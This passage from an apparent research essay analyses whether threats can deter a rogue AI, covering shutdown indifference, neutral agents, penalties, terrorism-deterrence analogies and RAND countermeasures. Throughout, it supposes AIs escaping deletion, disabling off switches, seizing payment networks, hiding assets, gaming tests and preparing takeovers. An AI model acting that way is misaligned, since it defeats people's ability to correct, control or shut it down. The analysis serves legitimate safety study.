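Suppose an AI's operators have announced that they will delete it tonight, and it considers deletion the worst possible outcome. Complying and trying but failing to escape are both worth 0 to it, since both end in deletion, and escaping is worth 100. The government threatens to destroy everything the AI would gain by escaping, and the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the government would do so. Escaping is now worth 10 on average, but any chance of 10 is better than a certain 0, so the AI tries to escape however poor its odds.

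Economists have studied a milder version of this problem in accident law. In 1986 Steven Shavell analysed the "judgment-proof" defendant, who has too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose a business has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage and could remove the risk by spending $5,000. A rich owner who would have to pay for the damage spends the money, because the expected bill is $100,000. An owner with only $10,000 can lose no more than that, so their expected bill is $1,000 and the precaution isn't worth $5,000 to them.

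The poor owner still has $10,000 to lose, so a cheap enough precaution would be worthwhile. The AI awaiting deletion has nothing to lose, so it can be deterred by improving its prospects but not by making the threat harsher. Such an improvement and the threat work much better together than either does alone. If the operators promised to keep a copy of the AI in storage, and it valued that at 5, it would act only if its chance of success exceeded 50%. Without the threat, it would act if its chance exceeded 5%.

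This AI is easy to confuse with one that merely accepts its own destruction. The second AI may still care about something that will outlast it, as a suicide attacker may care about a family or a cause. Y is then above zero, and a threat to what the AI cares about could work.

### Utility indifference

Researchers have also tried to build indifference into AIs deliberately, to make them easier to switch off. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Making the AI indifferent to the explosion would remove that reason.

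Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Utility indifference is an attempt to remove one of those reasons. It works in three steps:

1. Developers give the AI one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down once someone presses a button.
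2. For each action the AI could take beforehand, it calculates how much utility it would expect if nobody pressed the button, and how much if somebody did.
3. If somebody presses the button, the AI receives the difference as a compensating bonus.

Suppose the AI expects a utility of 100 if it keeps running and 5 if someone presses the button. Without the bonus, it would give up as much as 95 to stop a press that was otherwise certain. If it receives a bonus of 95 when the button is pressed, it expects 100 either way. Disabling the button would then leave it with 99 if doing so used up 1, so it leaves the button alone. It also has no reason to get someone to press the button.

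Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires that the AI want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself. The bonus doesn't achieve this. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an AI with the bonus behaves as if it were certain that nobody would ever shut it down, so it has no incentive to keep the shutdown mechanism working. It would also make long-term investments that it was very unlikely to be around to complete.

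The same feature weakens threats. If the government responds to an attack by pressing the button, the bonus makes up for the loss, and X is zero. X is still zero if the government would destroy data centres only when it also pressed the button, because the AI evaluates each action as if nobody will press it. To deter this AI, the government would have to threaten damage that would happen even if nobody pressed the button.

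### Thornley's neutral agents

Thornley proposes training AIs to have a different kind of indifference. They would have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens to an AI from the start of its run until shutdown, and its length is how long the AI runs. An AI trained this way might prefer making five paperclips in a day to making four in a day, but have no preference between running for a day and running for a year, however many paperclips it made in each.

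Together with some other conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet, this leads to *neutrality*, which means that the AI never gives anything up just to change how long it is likely to run. Thornley compares the AI to someone who has no preference between the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel, and so won't bribe the server to make one flavour more likely.

In Thornley's main example, an AI cares only about making paperclips, and people want to shut it down. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and then has a 10% chance of continuing to run and making 2 more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of making the other 2. It makes an average of 1.2 paperclips by allowing shutdown and 1.8 by resisting, so an ordinary AI resists. A neutral AI compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. In a short run, it makes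 1 paperclip if it allows shutdown and none if it resists. In a long run, it makes 3 if it allows shutdown and 2 if it resists. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the neutral AI allows it.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to choose randomly between the best short run and the best long run. They then tested whether the models would accept a lower score at each length to make a longer run more likely. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For both models, the share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from more than half to almost none. Llama also became less likely to extend its run when doing so would have raised its score at each length. The training can reduce attempts to influence shutdown, but the tests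 were written multiple-choice questions, which the models could answer without having lasting goals.

### Threatening a neutral agent

Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents can be reckless. In one example, an AI can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and then another $100 in a second stage if it hasn't been shut down. The chance of shutdown before the second stage is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the neutral AI steals because it compares the options separately for each outcome, and stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down.

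A threat to infrastructure can fail in the same way. Suppose a neutral AI earns 10 units a year by complying and could earn 15 a year by seizing the payment network. It cares only about what happens while it runs, and it will run for either one year or ten. The table compares what it would earn under different responses, assuming it is sure the seizure would succeed.

| What the AI does, and how the government responds | Earnings in a one-year run | Earnings in a ten-year run | Does the response deter the AI? |
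|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 10 | 100 | – |
| Seizes the network, and the government makes a one-year run 99% likely | 15 | 150 | No |
| Seizes the network, and the government immediately disables data centres but leaves the AI running | 5 | 50 | Yes |
| Seizes the network, and the government disables data centres after a year but leaves the AI running | 15 | 60 | Yes, if it gives both lengths equal weight |

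The early shutdown would deter an ordinary AI that expected a 99% chance of a ten-year run if it complied, since complying would be worth about 99 units and seizing the network about 16. It would not deter the neutral AI, which ignores the change in probability and would earn more by seizing the network at either run length. Immediate damage to the data centres would deter the neutral AI, because seizing the network would then earn it less at either length.

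If the damage comes after a year, seizing the network gains the AI 5 units in a one-year run and loses it 40 in a longer one. Neutrality alone doesn't determine whether the AI does this. Thornley derives a stronger condition, under which the AI takes a weighted sum of its expected utilities at each run length, using fixed weights that developers can influence through training. If the one-year run has more than about 89% of the weight, the AI seizes the network.

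Disabling the data centres and switching off the AI at the same time would not deter the AI in the example, although a government would probably want to do both. If the government always did both together after a year, a ten-year run would mean that it had not retaliated. The AI would expect 150 units from a ten-year run and 15 from a one-year run, so it would seize the network. To deter it, the government would have to damage the infrastructure and leave a hostile AI running. The combined response could work if the AI also cared about the world after its own shutdown, because the damage would then make even a one-year run worse.

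The effect of a threatened blackout also depends on how shutdown is defined. Thornley suggests defining it as the receipt of a specific signal, so that a robot can be neutral about shutdown and still avoid getting hit by a car. In Thornley's example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road immediately, with an even chance of earning 4 units or nothing, or wait for a gap in the traffic and earn 3. It waits, because crossing immediately earns an average of 2. A blackout that cut the robot's power without sending the signal would be more like the car accident than like shutdown, so the threat of a blackout could deter the robot. But the robot would also have a reason to protect its power supply.

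Thornley suggests that people could use threats of this kind to deter an AI from resisting shutdown. They could pledge to frustrate its interests if they caught it resisting, for example by refusing to trade with it. This would make resistance worse for each length of time the AI might run before shutdown, and a neutral AI responds to differences of that kind.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares neutral agents to a tax dodger who reasons that he shouldn't pay because he would rather not have paid whether or not he goes to jail. He overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. You would rather keep the $10 whether or not someone smashes the windscreen, but you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely.

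Thornley replies that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers an intact windscreen to a smashed one. A neutral AI has no such preference about how long it runs, so it isn't being irrational. This is a fair defence of the AI's rationality, and it also explains why the threat fails, since the shady character can't collect $10 from someone who doesn't care about the windscreen.

Thorstad mainly objects that neutrality makes AIs less useful. In one example, an AI collecting coins can press a button to lengthen its run and reach more of them. A neutral AI presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Thornley accepts that neutral agents will sometimes make choices we dislike, but argues that we could then switch them off and retrain them. If retraining made the AI dislike theft enough that theft's value to it fell from $2 to nothing, the AI would choose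 to work. Retraining changes the AI's goals instead of threatening them, and is possible only because the AI doesn't resist.

### When a threat becomes an incentive

In *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose building AIs that want to be shut down. They argue that this desire would work as a tripwire, because an AI that became capable enough to escape human control would use its new abilities to shut itself down rather than harm anyone. To get useful work from it, people would have to keep it away from its off switch and shut it down only once the work was done.

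If an AI wants to be shut down, threatening to cut the power to its data centres gives it a reason to attack. Suppose it values immediate shutdown at 100 and shutdown after a year's work at 80. It attacks the payment network if it is more than 80% sure that the government would respond by switching it off at once. Making the threat more credible therefore makes an attack more likely. The attack need not succeed, since the AI's operators would presumably delete it after a failed attempt.

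Any blackout that stopped the factories would advance the wild-rivers AI's goal. A shutdown-seeking AI's only goal, however, is to stop running, so a blackout that left it running on a backup generator would not help it.

Soares and colleagues raised the worry that an AI that wants to be shut down would manipulate people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. How serious it is probably depends on what else would get the AI switched off. An AI that could get switched off just by asking would have no reason to attack anything, though it would also have little reason to work. But if people ignored its requests and responded only to serious harm, causing that harm would be its best option.

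A government could instead threaten to keep a misbehaving AI running for longer. This would deter a shutdown-seeking AI if the threat were credible, but it is hard to believe that a government would leave a dangerous system switched on. The threat might also give the AI a reason to destroy the computers on which people could restart it.

### Easier to correct, harder to threaten

An AI that is indifferent to shutdown is easier to correct and harder to threaten, because it has no reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Thorstad discusses a theorem from Thornley (2024) that makes this connection precise. Under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. A threat of shutdown works only on an AI with that preference, so if the assumptions hold, any AI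 that the threat could deter would also have a motive to disable the button.

Thorstad questions the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, only about what follows. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running unless someone asked it to stop. An urgent request to shut down could also change the AI's beliefs, because it is evidence that continuing would do harm. Such an AI would have something to lose and still cooperate. But Thorstad's argument relies on the AI caring about human preferences, and an AI that cares enough to obey an unwelcome order is unlikely to attack a payment network.

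Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over every other task, so that no gain from a task, however large, could justify evading them. An AI with this priority could still dislike losing computing power, so a threat could influence it when nobody had told it to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues say this priority is hard to train into an AI from examples of human choices, because whether people want the AI to shut down depends on what they have just told it.

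The conflict is also less severe for threats to infrastructure than for threats to the AI's own survival. A neutral AI may not mind being shut down but still mind losing the chip factories it needs while it runs. A government could threaten the factories and keep the off switch for correction, as long as it did not rely on using both at once. The AI would then have a reason to defend the factories but not to resist shutdown.

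If developers can choose, making an AI easy to correct seems more valuable than making it possible to deter with threats. Switching off a cooperative AI is easy and can be done after any mistake, whereas carrying out a threat against the grid hurts everyone who uses it. The threat matters more for an AI whose developers tried to make it indifferent to shutdown and failed. Partial success could cause problems, because the AI might care too little about shutdown to be deterred by a threat but enough to disable an off switch when that was easy.

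### Whether to give AIs something to lose

Some legal scholars want AIs to respond to penalties. *'Hard AI crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) considers an AI trader that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. The AI lacks the qualities that would make it criminally responsible, and no human deserves punishment for what it did. The paper argues that sanctions can deter an AI even if nobody can meaningfully blame it, because it can count sanctions against an action when deciding what to do. A project described in *AI Crime*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, would require developers to build an "AI deterrence formula" into their agents and punish those who failed to.

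Suppose manipulating the market would earn $1 million, and the formula assumes a 30% chance of detection and a $5 million penalty. The expected penalty is $1.5 million, so the AI trades honestly. The AI doesn't need to own anything or fear for its survival, because the penalty is part of its goal. In Carlsmith's terms, the formula works like an inhibition. But it works only if developers can reliably shape the AI's goals, and a government considering a threat to the grid is probably facing an AI whose developers failed to do that.

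Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, look for a penalty that doesn't rely on the AI's own calculations. They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, so that if it causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. When a ship's owner is out of reach, maritime law lets courts arrest the ship and sell it or its cargo to pay the claim. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI's operating capital or "arrest" its software, and argue that this wouldn't require anyone to decide whether the AI was conscious.

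A court could sanction an AI that needs money to pursue its goals by seizing that money. Seizing an account also hurts far fewer people than a blackout, which makes the threat more credible. But the AI must have enough capital for the loss to matter, or it will be judgment-proof like Shavell's defendant. Stopping the software would do little to deter an AI indifferent to shutdown.

Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work well on AIs that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. This is a problem for both fines and blackouts, because an authority has to notice an offence and trace it to the right AI before punishing anyone.

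DeBardeleben objects that giving AIs a personal stake could be dangerous. Human operators know that misconduct could end their careers, but an AI has no career to lose, and prison can't deter it. DeBardeleben accepts that future AIs might come to care about their reputation or continued operation, and that penalties might then deter them. But an AI with a strong drive to preserve itself might also resist shutdown or hide its defects. Penalties would help only if the authorities could impose them reliably without giving the AI new reasons to evade control. DeBardeleben would instead keep the process that proposes an action separate from those that approve and audit it.

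Giving an AI something to lose is riskiest when the stake is its own survival, because the AI could protect it by disabling the off switch. A limited stake in money or computing time would be safer, especially if the AI were neutral about shutdown. Such an AI might hide some of its money, but it would have no reason to resist being shut down. A limited stake could discourage fraud or small thefts, since the courts could still take the stake away. It would do much less to prevent a takeover, because an AI that had seized the payment network could stop a court from freezing its accounts.

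## What research on deterring terrorists adds

An AI that accepts its own deletion for the sake of a goal resembles a suicide attacker, and governments have far more experience with suicide attackers than with such AIs. Trager and Zagorcheva wrote *Deterring Terrorism* to dispute the view that threats cannot stop terrorists. Many officials and scholars reached that view after September 11, 2001, and it also appeared in the US National Security Strategy of 2002. Most of the paper's argument depends on what a group wants, so much of it also applies to AIs.

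### Three doubts about deterring terrorists

Sceptics said that terrorists are irrational, that they want their goals too much to fear punishment, and that they lack a "return address" where a state could retaliate.

Calling terrorist groups irrational confuses a group with its most fanatical members. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics that serve those goals. Groups took up suicide attacks because such attacks had worked against democracies. They also set ideology aside when it suits them, as al-Qaida did when it cooperated with Iraqi Baathists before the 2003 war. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, adds that leaders have to recruit, train, arm and fund their followers, which gives a state several activities to punish or disrupt.

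Extreme motivation is a more serious obstacle, because a threat of death does not stop someone who is willing to die. But a large attack needs many people, and some of them, such as financiers, have property and comfortable lives to lose. Even the most committed members want their cause to succeed, so a state that can set it back has something to threaten them with.

Threatening a group's cause also helps when its members are hard to find, because a state can often damage the cause without finding them. It can send military aid to the government the group is fighting, press that government to make no concessions, or support a rival group. Trager and Zagorcheva add that highly motivated groups hate to run even small risks to their goals, which makes threats against those goals more powerful.

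That last step is less convincing, because a group that cares intensely about its cause also gains more from an attack that advances it. Multiplying both the value of complying and the value of success by ten doesn't change the threshold in the deterrence condition. Strong motivation makes a threat to the cause more effective than a threat to the members' lives, but it doesn't make that threat outweigh the prospect of winning.

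### Motivation and preference overlap

Trager and Zagorcheva classify terrorist groups on two scales. One is motivation, which they define as how much a group values its political goals over everything else, including life, liberty and property. The other is how far the deterring state could accommodate some of those goals, which determines how much the two sides' preferences overlap. Dividing each scale in half gives four kinds of group.

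| | The state could accommodate some of the group's goals | The group's goals are directly opposed to the state's |
|---|---|---|
| **Less motivated** | Threaten lives, liberty or property, and perhaps the goals too | Threaten lives, liberty or property |
| **Highly motivated** | Accommodate some goals and threaten to stop | No threat works permanently, but the group may hold back for a time |

Deterrence by denial can help against all four, because a group has less reason to attack if it expects to achieve little.

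Overlap is more common than the rhetoric of terrorist groups suggests. Most of the 42 groups on the 2005 US list of foreign terrorist organisations cared mainly about a local conflict in which the United States had little stake. The United States could offer to stay out of such a conflict and threaten to intervene if the group helped al-Qaida.

Two enemies may also both want to limit the violence between them. In 1996 an Israeli bombardment drove 400,000 Lebanese from their homes but failed to break the militant group Hezbollah. Hezbollah then agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians, though the two kept fighting in southern Lebanon. These limits lasted about ten years. Trager and Zagorcheva reported that the agreement had generally held, but a few months after their article appeared, Israel and Hezbollah went to war and Hezbollah fired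 rockets into Israeli cities.

An accommodation supports deterrence only if the state can take it back. Releasing captured militants may reduce a group's grievances, but it gives the state no leverage over what the group does next. A promise to stay out of a local war does give the state leverage, because the state can break it. Accommodation can also encourage other groups to demand the same treatment.

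Trager and Zagorcheva think that only parts of the al-Qaida network are both highly motivated and directly opposed to the United States. Even such a group may show *temporary deterrence*, holding back while it builds strength for a larger strike. This might explain why terrorists carried out fewer attacks in the 1990s but killed more people in each. A state can use the pause to weaken the group, but it is in danger if it mistakes the pause for success.

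### Threats against the early stages of a plot

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that states should threaten to punish the early steps of a terrorist plot. The September 11 attackers, for example, had to recruit, raise money, obtain visas and take flying lessons before they could attack. A plotter gives up when the expected punishment outweighs the value of success multiplied by its probability. That probability is lowest at the start, so a weaker threat can be enough to deter the plotter then.

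Suppose complying is worth 10 to an AI and a successful takeover is worth 100. When the AI first considers the plan, it has a 20% chance of success, so starting is worth 20 and an expected penalty of 10 is enough to deter it. Just before the final step, its chance of success is 90%, so going ahead is worth 90 and deterring it takes an expected penalty of at least 80. A penalty of 20 that the AI thinks is 50% likely would therefore deter it at the start, but even a certain penalty of 20 would not deter it just before the final step.

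Early penalties also suit a government that relies on shared infrastructure. If an AI secretly rented a server, the government could credibly threaten to take away some of the AI's computing time, but nobody would believe a threat to black out a country over it.

Early steps are hard to punish because they often look innocent. Many ordinary tasks involve renting a server or asking for a new permission, and a government that punished every such step would give AIs little reason to expect better treatment for complying. The AI could also start the plan and abandon it if the odds looked poor, which makes starting more attractive than the calculation implies. If the takeover were worth 10,000 instead of 100, even a 20% chance would be worth 2,000, so a mild penalty would not deter the AI at either stage.

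### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

The main test of the classification is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, or MILF, which fought for Muslim autonomy in the southern Philippines. It kept fighting after government troops overran its main base in 2000, which suggests that it was highly motivated. Intelligence sources also reported that it had opened training camps to foreign militants at Osama bin Laden's request. But its core aims were local. It condemned the September 11 attacks and rejected a call for holy war against the United States.

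After 2001 the American and Philippine governments threatened to have the MILF added to the US terrorist list, which would have restricted its fundraising abroad. The US ambassador warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian militant group. Meanwhile, the Philippine government was negotiating over autonomy. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army information about a kidnapping gang that had split from it.

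Trager and Zagorcheva contrast this with the use of force against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group in the same region. In 2002, an operation involving about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops killed several hundred of its members. But most of the leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and continued its bombings.

The MILF's later history fits the classification well. Under a 2014 peace deal, it agreed to lay down its arms in exchange for a larger and more powerful autonomous region and help for its 40,000 fighters to return to ordinary life. In September 2026 the region held its first election, and two rival parties with roots in the MILF won 31 and 30 of the 80 seats (ABC News, *Former Muslim rebels lead results in first election held in southern Philippine region*, 2026). The new parliament chose the MILF's former military leader as chief minister by 51 votes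 to 27 (Asian Journal, *Macacua elected Bangsamoro chief minister as first regular Parliament takes office*, 2026). The peace process continues, and in November the Philippine president met MILF leaders to discuss how to sustain it (Guay, *Marcos meets MILF leaders to advance peace process in BARMM*, 2026).

The former rebels now run a government, which gives them much more to lose than they had in 2002. But the deal did not pacify everyone in the region. In 2017 militants linked to the Islamic State seized the city of Marawi, and the five-month siege killed more than 1,100 people, most of them militants.

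### How strong the evidence is

When no attack happens, a state can't easily tell whether its threat prevented one or nobody was planning one. Wilner notes that history rarely records the attacks that threats prevented. The MILF case avoids this common problem in deterrence research. The group had cooperated with al-Qaida before, so it was evidently willing to do so in some circumstances. The American and Philippine governments also changed their policy unexpectedly, starting an aggressive campaign of threats only after September 11 and a series of attacks in 2002 linked to al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, so researchers can compare the group's conduct before and after the change.

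This is still only one case, and the threats came with an offer of autonomy. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that they can only speculate about what moved the peace talks forward, because the talks began before September 11. The public warnings they quote date from 2003, after the MILF had promised to help with arrests, although they think officials had probably made other threats in private. Since 2014 the peace has looked more like the result of a good offer than of threats.

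The comparison with Abu Sayyaf is weaker still, since that group differed from the MILF in more than how governments treated it. It had hundreds of members and seemed to want ransom money above all. The classification implies that a group that cares mainly about money should be easy to deter by threatening lives and property. The operation doesn't test this, because the troops were trying to destroy the group and free its hostages.

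An earlier review, the US National Research Council's *Discouraging Terrorism* (2002), was more cautious. Its panel was asked "What do terrorists value?" but thought it would be irresponsible to produce a list of those things with matching threats. Terrorists keep their motives secret, so outsiders have to infer them from targets and public statements, and what a group values changes with its leaders, its opportunities and its enemies' behaviour.

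The panel named some things that terrorists value, including their families, comrades, organisations, weapons and funds, their vision of the future, and their own lives unless they have chosen to die. But deterrence based on these things can fail. The state may not foresee the attack and so never make the threat. The group may disbelieve the threat, treat it as a provocation, or decide that the attack is worth the punishment. A scattered network may have no leader who could make everyone comply. The National Research Council concluded that direct deterrence would be "only somewhat effective" and that excessive retaliation could win the terrorists new supporters. It recommended working through third parties whom the terrorists were more likely to believe.

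Wilner is more optimistic than the panel but calls the findings preliminary and raises two further problems. The United States had vowed to destroy al-Qaida, so al-Qaida had no reason to think giving up terrorism would bring any relief. Stronger defences may also redirect attackers instead of discouraging them. After airport security improved, plotters in 2006 planned to bring down airliners with liquid explosives.

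This research shows that some highly motivated groups will change their behaviour when a state can help or harm their cause. It gives little idea of how often this happens, or how much of the effect is due to threats.

### Putting an AI's goal at risk

An AI can be rational even if its goal looks mad. Much of the terrorism debate was about whether terrorists are rational, and a paperclip maximiser that plans well and counts its losses meets that requirement. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that AI agents already respond to disincentives, such as by moving a task to the cloud when old hardware makes it slow. They infer that competent agents will respond to legal penalties in the same way. This seems plausible, but a threat only works if the agent notices and believes it, while slow hardware delays the agent regardless.

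Many AIs would be more strongly motivated than any terrorist. An AI with a single goal may have no family, home or social standing to lose, and may value its own survival only because it helps with the goal. Threats to its life or liberty would then deter it only by endangering the goal, so the main question is preference overlap.

An AI that wanted only to prove theorems would be highly motivated but easy to accommodate, because nobody objects to that goal. A government could give it computing time every month and threaten to stop if it misbehaved. If the government instead gave it a data centre of its own, it might be unable to take the data centre back, just as it might be unable to recapture prisoners it had released.

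The wild-rivers AI wants every dam and factory gone, so threatening it with a blackout wouldn't deter it. A government could instead remove a few dams and threaten to rebuild them. Rebuilding them would set back the AI's goal and hurt the population much less than a blackout. Whether this threat deterred the AI would depend on how many rivers it could expect to gain by force. Only an AI with a goal like human suffering would have preferences directly opposed to people's, because it would reject any outcome that they could accept.

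The paperclip maximiser falls somewhere in between. It wants resources that people also want, but both sides would lose if a conflict destroyed a large part of those resources. A group with goals like this would be an adversary, but its goals would not be directly opposed to people's, so a bargain is possible in principle for as long as people can still do serious damage.

An advantage of threatening infrastructure is that a government could cut the supply of electricity or chips without finding every copy of an AI, just as a state could harm the MILF's cause without finding its members. Arbel and colleagues point out that all AIs need resources, especially computing power, whatever their goals. This need gives others leverage over AIs, although people usually cite it as a reason to fear that AIs will seize resources. The leverage is weak if the AI can replace what it loses, or if it will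 have achieved its goal before the loss takes effect.

### Whom the threat addresses

To solve the return-address problem, a government has to find an AI and also know which AI it is threatening, which is harder than it is with people. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does something wrong, Anna takes the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law must punish Betty herself. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, and the law must punish both to deter them.

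AI copies can resemble either pair. Suppose a thousand copies of an AI are running, one attacks, and the government shuts down one copy in response.

- If the copies share a goal and contribute to it equally, the government can punish the right copy every time and the goal will lose only a thousandth of its workforce. The loss share L is 0.001 and the execution probability q is 1.
- If each copy cares only about its own work, being shut down would cost the attacker everything. But if the government can't tell the copies apart and picks one at random, q is only 0.001.

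In both cases qL is 0.001, so the threat has almost no effect. Better detective work would solve this problem only for the copies with separate goals. To deter the copies that share a goal, the government would have to threaten all of them.

A blackout that stopped every copy would deter both kinds, and nobody would have to tell them apart. But it would also punish innocent copies, which gives them less reason to behave well. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 0.1% chance of attacking in a given year, a copy that behaved well would still face a 63% chance that at least one of the others would attack. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that using force against many groups at once gives them a common interest. In the Philippines, communist rebels announced that they would join forces with the MILF after Western governments branded them terrorists and froze their assets. A threat to every AI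 on a grid could similarly unite AIs that would otherwise have nothing in common.

It may also be unclear where one AI ends and another begins. An agent can start copies of itself for a few minutes, hand work to models from other companies, and have its own model replaced halfway through a project. Arbel and colleagues propose using the law to create an identifiable entity that can be punished. AIs would act through an "algorithmic corporation", which has human owners, holds money and computing power, and signs each of its actions with a digital certificate. The AIs controlling it would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste its resources. A court could then fine the corporation and expect the fine to affect the goals of the AIs responsible. This could work well for AIs that want to trade. An AI that had escaped and was preparing a takeover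 would have no reason to sign its actions, though it might need to deal with companies that required a certificate.

Officials face a similar problem at a larger scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND exercise series that began in spring 2025, gave four groups of officials and analysts the roles of senior US national security officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, robots and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare for conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks.

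A week later in the scenario, the players learned that rogue AI agents were responsible. They still didn't know what to threaten, because the agents never communicated and their motives were unknown. Players said they needed to better understand what such an AI might want. Smith and colleagues also report that players looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These are mostly forms of denial, which doesn't require knowing who the attacker is. The exercises show what officials would want to know in a crisis, but not how a real AI would respond to those officials.

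### Where the comparison fails

Much of the case for deterring terrorists relies on differences between the people in a group. Financiers can lose their money, young recruits may have doubts, and a local commander may care more about the village than about a global war. A state can threaten each of them separately and give some of them a reason to inform on the rest. Copies of one AI with a shared goal may not differ in ways a state could exploit. None of them is motivated by money, and even a copy certain to be deleted may see no reason to betray the others.

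Trager and Zagorcheva also suggest that a state without the resources to fight several groups at once should threaten to concentrate on whichever proves the most dangerous, so that each tries to be less violent than the others. The groups have no reason to trust one another, so they can't easily agree to attack together. This might work on AIs with different goals. It would fail on copies that shared a goal, because they would have no reason to compete to avoid being the target. Copies of the same model would also tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a government might see no attacks for years and then many at once.

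Temporary deterrence is more dangerous with AIs than with terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva doubt that terrorists will wait long, since somebody may discover their preparations. An AI could prepare in the open, because its preparations may look like ordinary business. While it waited, it might also grow much stronger relative to the government, which terrorist groups rarely do. A government would have no evidence comparable to the MILF's past links with al-Qaida from which to predict what a quiet AI would do if the threat disappeared.

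Governments have some advantages over AIs that they lack against terrorists. Developers can test an AI, study its internal workings and compare copies of it under different conditions, none of which is possible with a hidden militant cell. However, a capable AI might recognise a test and change its behaviour.

Mixed motives make terrorist groups vulnerable, and the people who help a rogue AI may have mixed motives too. Until it can manage without human labour, the AI will need people to sell it computing time, repair its machines or move its money. These people resemble the financiers and state sponsors of terrorism. Most would do it for pay, and some might not know whom they were working for. The threat of prison or fines can deter people like that, even if nobody knows what the AI wants.

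## Threats that harm the threatener, and agents that refuse threats

Someone tempted to help a rogue AI can easily believe a threat of prison, because courts send people to prison every day with little harm to the state. A threat to black out a whole country is harder to believe, which lowers q, the AI's estimate of the chance that the government will carry it out.

MIRI divides credibility into capability (having the technical means) and will (the resolve to use them despite the harm to oneself). If an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the government could black out the country and a 50% chance that it would do so if it could, q is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

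### Why a government might not go through with it

Suppose that losing the payment network to an AI would do people 30 units of harm, and a blackout would do 60. Once the AI has the network, a blackout that couldn't win it back would raise the total harm from 30 to 90. Even a blackout with a 70% chance of restoring human control would prevent only 21 units of harm on average, less than the 60 it would cause. The government would have good reason to cause a blackout if the AI was about to take over the whole country and this would do 300 units of harm, because the same 70% chance would then prevent 210 units on average.

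The threat is therefore more believable when cutting the power would also help to defeat the AI than when it would be pure revenge. An AI that understood this could limit itself to attacks less harmful than a blackout. Once it had won, it could also promise to keep hospitals and water pumps running for as long as the power stayed on, which would give the government even less reason to retaliate.

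### Three ways to strike at an AI everywhere

A credible threat also requires the means to carry it out. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer considers them as ways to disable an AI that has already spread around the world, and does not consider deterrence.

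The most destructive of these threats is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by detonating nuclear warheads in space. At full strength, the pulse can induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small electronics. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth, and large data centres may be built in ways that protect them. Each warhead would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 of them. Nobody can know how much damage they would do without detonating them. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the AI's chips, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war.

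Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Halting the routing of traffic would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States. Physically cutting the connections would mean disabling more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea cables. Disabling only the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but an AI might still get through on private links and satellites. A shutdown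 would also disrupt banks, emergency services and traffic control, and people would have to hunt down the AI without the internet.

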